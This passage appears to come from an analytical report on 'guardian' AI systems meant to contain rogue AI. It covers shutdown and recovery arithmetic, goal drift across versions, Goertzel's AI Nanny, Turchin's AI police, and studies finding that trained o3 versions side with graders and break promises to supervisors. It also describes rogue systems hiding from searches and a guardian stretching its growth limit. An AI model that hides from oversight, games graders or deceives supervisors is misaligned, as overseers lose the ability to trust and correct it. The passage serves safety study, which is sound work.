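A rogue system that had collected enough chips before the guardian imposed a limit could keep using them. Players in the Washington exercise concluded that even a worldwide shutdown might miss such a system, but the exercise shows only what they believed. Neither the estimates of the returns to software research nor the evidence on computing power settles how quickly a system running on a few computers could recover.

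The catch-up formula helps explain why an almost complete shutdown might not be enough. If a shutdown removes 99% of a rogue's copies, and the survivors double in number every two months once people turn the machines back on, the rogue returns to its former size in about 13 months. A shutdown that leaves only one copy in a thousand delays this by less than seven months. Only removing every copy, or keeping the survivors from multiplying, would permanently prevent the rogue's recovery.

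When the players switched off the rogue's competitors, they acted as if they had enough time to build safer replacements. If a guardian had been running on isolated machines, it could have kept improving while the shutdown held the rogue back. Governments would have to decide in advance which systems to leave running, and they might be reluctant to trust any AI just after another had gone rogue.

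Gruetzemacher warns against restoring damaged or disconnected systems too soon. He distinguishes containing a rogue, which keeps it from doing more harm, from neutralising it, which removes the threat. If people lift the restrictions while the rogue is only contained, he writes, this "essentially resets the clock" to the conditions before the shutdown. The second attempt might go worse for people than the first, because the rogue would have learned how they respond.

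The pressure to restore everything would be enormous. Shutting down power and production would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher expects a contained rogue to keep quiet, so people might suffer from the shutdown while seeing no sign of danger. He would keep each restriction in place until checks confirmed that the threat was gone. He also suggests restarting data centres in a limited "safe mode" so that people can examine them before returning them to normal use.

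Societies could give a guardian more time to search for the rogue by preparing for a long shutdown. Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening food and medicine supplies and building backup power, which would make a long shutdown less harmful. Officials would then be more willing to order one and less likely to end it early. These preparations do not depend on being cleverer than the rogue.

The search might still have no clear end. Suppose people think there is an even chance that a rogue system is hiding, and that a thorough monthly search would find it 20% of the time. After a year of finding nothing, the chance that one is there falls to about 6%, and after two years to 0.5%. But this assumes that each search has an independent 20% chance of finding it. If the rogue is hidden where no existing method can find it, repeating the search gives no further evidence about whether it is there.

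A guardian could accept that uncertainty if the hidden rogue couldn't grow. Chips wear out, so a rogue that couldn't replace them would gradually lose computing power. But the rogue might have taken enough chips to continue its research, and limiting everyone else's AI development would then hold back the guardian more than the rogue.

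## Must the guardian itself keep growing?

To keep a permanent capability lead, a guardian AI would have to improve about as fast as its rivals, and each improvement might change its goals. A guardian that never changed would avoid this risk, but rivals would eventually overtake it unless it limited their progress.

Suppose a guardian's makers release a new version every four months, and each version has a small, independent chance that its aims change without anyone noticing. The table shows how likely the guardian is to keep its original aims, for two assumed values of that chance.

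| Years | New versions | Aims unchanged if 1% of versions go wrong | Aims unchanged if 0.1% go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 50 | 150 | 22% | 86% |
| 200 | 600 | 0.2% | 55% |

Nobody knows the real error rate, and it might fall as people get better at checking. But makers who keep rebuilding a guardian, rather than building it once, take this risk every time, so they need an extremely low error rate to be safe for long.

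### Goertzel's AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a guardian with a nearly fixed design. Goertzel calls it only somewhat more intelligent than people, but puts the gap at roughly that between people and apes, which is large. The guardian would have access to online and physical surveillance systems worldwide, control a huge number of robots, and be connected to factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings.

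The Nanny would choose the actions it calculated would best serve a list of goals. It would help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of things such as food and housing, and it would prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do this work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. If thoughtful people believed it had misunderstood its goals, it would have to consider what they said.

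The Nanny would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel picked for convenience. If people still didn't know how to create a superintelligence safely by then, they could restart the Nanny for another couple of centuries. If they learned how after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which doesn't trouble Goertzel because he expects life under the Nanny to be pleasant.

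Goertzel accepts that these limits would keep the Nanny from becoming dramatically more intelligent, and thinks the sacrifice is worth making for a while. When asked how the Nanny would notice somebody building a smarter system, he compares it to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees.

That comparison works only while the Nanny is more intelligent than everything it supervises. Even a 1,000-fold lead would run out within 200 years if a rival doubled its ability every 20 years, and the best AI systems now improve far faster than that. So the Nanny would have to hold back almost all AI development outside its control for two centuries, while allowing enough research for people to learn to build its successor.

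Goertzel's answer to another objection has a similar weakness. Omohundro argued that almost any AI would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this applies to an AI competing with others about as strong as itself, and that the Nanny would have no such competitors unless somebody got past its defences. If somebody did, the Nanny would be under pressure to seek more power and improve itself, and its makers would lose one of their main reasons for expecting it not to.

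### Turchin's AI police

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin describes a weaker guardian he calls "AI police", a surveillance system whose power comes mostly from huge amounts of data rather than general intelligence.

Turchin expects the most likely builder to be an intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower. The agency would use narrow AI to gain an advantage over other countries, take control of the world, and then watch for unauthorised AI research and for biological and nuclear threats. It would then either ban advanced AI research or let it continue slowly by some safe route. Turchin says he does not recommend the plan, which could be dangerous and immoral, but presents it as what a rational government might do.

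The agency would have to know that it was ahead before it acted, because a mistake could start a world war. Turchin thinks an advantage in intelligence gathering would be the easiest to confirm. In the Second World War, Allied codebreakers could infer that they were ahead because Germany would probably have switched to harder codes if it could break codes equally well. The agency could also quickly adapt an intelligence-gathering system for policing, since both involve finding out what people are doing. An AI that was good only at planning nuclear wars would be little use for policing, so its owners would have to build another system quickly. Turchin thinks any advantage from narrow AI may last no more than a year.

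The AI police would put monitoring tools in every research centre that could do dangerous work. It would also look for early signs of trouble, as New Orleans police did when they used Palantir software to identify people who might commit crimes. Turchin's main worry is that the system would fail to monitor the people who run it. Corrupt officials might use it for private gain, and would probably plan badly because they would care mostly about staying in power.

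Turchin recognises that the AI police might not be able to remain unchanged. The world government might fail to foresee new dangers if it did not develop more advanced AI, but developing it would create the problem of controlling it.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, look for a level of ability between these two problems. They describe four possible levels for a guardian:

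- a surveillance network with little intelligence, which only enforces a ban on self-improving AI;
- a large neural network that relies on stored knowledge, or perhaps a simulated human mind running at high speed;
- a network of narrow AI systems acting as police;
- a system as intelligent as Goertzel's Nanny.

They hope a guardian weaker than Goertzel's could be strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for people to control. To keep it from improving itself, they suggest building it from many neural networks whose workings are hard to understand. They also expect its enormous size to keep it from escaping onto the internet.

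These safeguards look weaker now than they did in 2019. The best AI systems are neural networks that nobody fully understands, yet they do a growing share of AI research, because a system can help train a better one without understanding how it works itself. The files for the largest open models fit on a portable drive. Limiting a guardian's computing power and its permission to train other systems would be a better way to stop it from growing, because people could check those limits from outside.

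### Does a limit on growth make a guardian easier to trust?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected in 2012 that building a safe AI Nanny would require solving almost all the safety problems of self-improving AI. If they are right, a fixed design achieves little, because anyone able to build a safe Nanny would nearly be able to build a safe superintelligence.

Goertzel had already rejected a stronger version of this objection, that building a Nanny would be harder than building a self-improving AI that kept its goals. He thinks building a Nanny would be a very large and difficult engineering project, but that nobody knows how to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself into something far more intelligent.

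He is right that a limit on growth would remove some of the makers' work. They would not have to show that the guardian's aims survived each round of improvement. Their tests would also stay relevant for longer, because the system they tested would be the one still running. But the world would still change, and the guardian might behave differently in situations that nobody had tested.

The makers would still have to give the guardian the right aims at the start and check that it had them. Goertzel admits that nobody can specify the Nanny's goals precisely. He relies on a requirement that it consider whether it has misunderstood them, but concedes that it could misunderstand that requirement too. He also imagines somebody discovering a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when the mistake can't be undone, and offers no remedy.

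The limit on growth would also need a precise definition. It is unclear whether buying more computers, or building a separate program that was better at hacking, would count as rapidly changing the Nanny's intelligence. Because the Nanny's goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work, it would have a strong reason to interpret the limit loosely if it found a rogue AI improving faster than it was.

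Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection is therefore strongest against a guardian as powerful as Goertzel's. It matters less for a system like the AI police, whose work people might be able to check, but Yudkowsky would answer that a system so weak could not stop other AIs. A limit on growth mainly reduces the danger from repeated changes, which builds up over decades, and does much less about the danger that the first version has the wrong aims.

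### How could a guardian trust its successors?

A guardian that improved itself would have to judge whether each successor would pursue the same goals. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a mathematical version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if its way of making decisions leads it to approve building another agent like itself with the same goals, like the next tile in a repeating pattern.

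Their simplest agent acts only if it can prove that the action will serve its goal. It constructs its proofs in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules, which can be called T. Suppose the agent is thinking of building a successor that also acts only on proofs in T. It cannot predict everything the successor will prove, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this impossible. For any statement φ, it says:

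if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

If T could guarantee all its own proofs, it would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

The agent can still trust a successor that uses a slightly weaker formal system. But that successor could trust only a still weaker one, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, the opposite of what a growing guardian needs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in some cases, but no general solution for agents that reason about probabilities, as any real guardian would have to.

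The result shows that a complete guarantee is difficult even for an idealised agent whose goal is written down exactly. Safe successors may still be possible, since a guardian could accept a small chance of error instead of demanding proof. Goertzel's Nanny would face the same problem when its 200 years ended and it had to hand over to something more intelligent than itself, though it would have had that time to prepare.

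A guardian could also grow by running more copies of a version people had already tested, which would leave its aims unchanged. The storage methods in *AGI and Lock-in* could keep those copies identical. The extra copies would help with large searches, but probably not with a kind of software flaw the tested version could not recognise.

Another possibility is to improve only the guardian's tools, without changing the part of it that holds its goals. This might work for a while, but if the tools became much more capable than the part directing them, that part would have as much trouble checking their work as people have checking AI.

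### Does further training change what an AI pursues?

Nobody writes down the goals of today's leading AI systems in a form a program could check. Much of their behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

Reinforcement learning can also change behaviour that the grader does not score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. If training makes each behaviour more common in proportion to its reward, the equation reduces to

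change in average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when behaviour with more of the trait tends to earn more reward and negative when it tends to earn less. In a small simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of the model's actions, but a separate trait rose when better actions tended to have it and fell when they tended not to. If none of the possible actions had the trait, it could not change.

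Suppose a guardian asks people for permission before half of its actions. Attempts in which it asks score 0.9 on average, because asking takes time, and the others score 1.0. It asks 47% of the time after one round of training, 26% after ten rounds, and 11% after twenty. Its makers might never have intended to discourage it from asking.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether training makes a model care more about what its grader rewards than about what people want. This more worrying change, which they call reward-seeking, is hard to observe because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do the job behave the same way whenever the grader rewards doing the job.

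The researchers, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred a behaviour X and users or OpenAI's leaders who preferred the opposite, Y. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. They then measured how often each copy did X:

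gap = rate of X when the grader prefers X − rate of X when the grader prefers Y

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader against the other party. Stating the preferences in the model's instructions would have been easier, but the model might not have believed them or might have realised it was being tested.

Most of the tests concerned harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option was better. The researchers first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three each model was trying to please.

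They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader. Their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little.

Another test was about honesty. The model could complete its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

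| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. It became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so its good behaviour seems to have depended on that belief. In a separate experiment on another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to cheat on its tests sided with the grader more strongly than the original did, and the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

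The results come mostly from coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that something about the documents favoured one side. The o3 versions also lacked safety training, which might have reduced the effect. But the same kind of training that made the model more capable also made it more responsive to what it thought the grader wanted.

If a growing guardian were a reward-seeker, this would undermine the checks on each new version. A reward-seeker may score well on tests of its aims because it is trying to pass them, so its makers could not easily tell whether version 30 had the same aims as version 29. Punishing bad behaviour might only teach it what the graders looked for. If it was pleasing the graders to protect some other aim, it would have no reason to continue once it was too powerful for them to correct.

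In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. One failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 results, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the details of the training.

One of those details may be how varied the training is. The simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that greater variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Even if an AI rarely thinks about its grader at first, enough variety can make such thinking dominant, because working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, while a habit suited to one kind of task helps only there.

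*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring how these training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

If this prediction is right, a guardian with broad abilities would be at greater risk than a narrow one. It would need training in hacking, persuasion, biology and whatever else its rivals might use against it, and more training each time they found something new. Turchin's AI police would need much less varied training.

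Training can also change a model for the better. OpenAI researchers found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved a model's results on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. The model improved in subjects outside its training and resisted prompts that tried to give it a harmful personality. Results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data were not good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

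A guardian's makers could therefore give every new version such training to counteract any drift. But they would judge its success partly by tests that a reward-seeker would also want to pass.

### How developers handle the trade-off now

AI companies face an early form of this problem because they use their models to help build the next ones. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable, which gives staff time to find problems in the model before it helps build its successor.

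Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, even though six weeks is more than two-thirds of the roughly two months between the leading American companies. If they are right, a developer can probably pause briefly without losing much of any lead it has, but short pauses also give everyone else very little extra time to prepare. How much safer such a pause makes the next model depends on what the company learns during it.

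METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report gives a reason to doubt that better checks would be enough. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

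Even if a guardian began too weak to do harm, its weakness would eventually stop keeping people safe if it kept improving. Its makers could prevent this by fixing its abilities while it was still too weak to do harm, provided a guardian that weak could do the job.

### Pressure from inside the project

In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Cederborg argues that even if a guardian held back every rival, its makers might rush the decision about whether to change it, because they would be competing with one another.

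Cederborg imagines people who have found a method of making themselves more intelligent and keep improving it. They build a limited AI that removes all outside threats and runs their minds as software, so they can take as long as they like to design a more powerful AI that will reorganise the world. They can launch the more powerful AI by majority vote. As a precaution, they give each new enhancement to only a quarter of the group.

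The newest generation then realises that its enhancement has changed its values. The others could find out at any moment and vote to take away its say. Its members' best chance of protecting what they now care about is to persuade everyone to launch quickly, with a popular plan that nobody has examined properly. They are the most capable people in the group, so they might succeed.

The plan could be years old and still have a serious flaw. Cederborg's example is Parliamentarian CEV, a proposal for an AI whose goals would come from what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. The proposal gave extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, but this went unnoticed for a long time. People who can build an AI that reliably pursues a chosen goal may not be good at seeing what is wrong with the goal.

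Cederborg offers this elaborate scenario as one example of a wider problem. A growing minority could put similar pressure on ordinary voters. Suppose the law requires a two-thirds majority to launch a powerful AI, 70% of voters support a particular design, and their share is falling by one percentage point a year. The supporters have just over three years before they lose the power to launch it, so they may act before anyone has finished checking the design.

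Each upgrade to a growing guardian would give some faction another chance to change the guardian's aims. A faction that expected to lose influence before the next upgrade would have a reason to rush the current one. A fixed guardian would offer fewer such chances. If nobody could bring forward the Nanny's handover, a shrinking majority could not use it to launch a superintelligence early. But as the handover approached, every faction would want to choose the successor, and those that expected to be weaker by then might try to break the arrangement sooner.

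Goertzel suggests developing the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process, mainly so that its builders cannot secretly program it to obey only them. This would also give people a chance to object to a rushed decision, but anyone who expected to lose a vote would still have an incentive to act before it.
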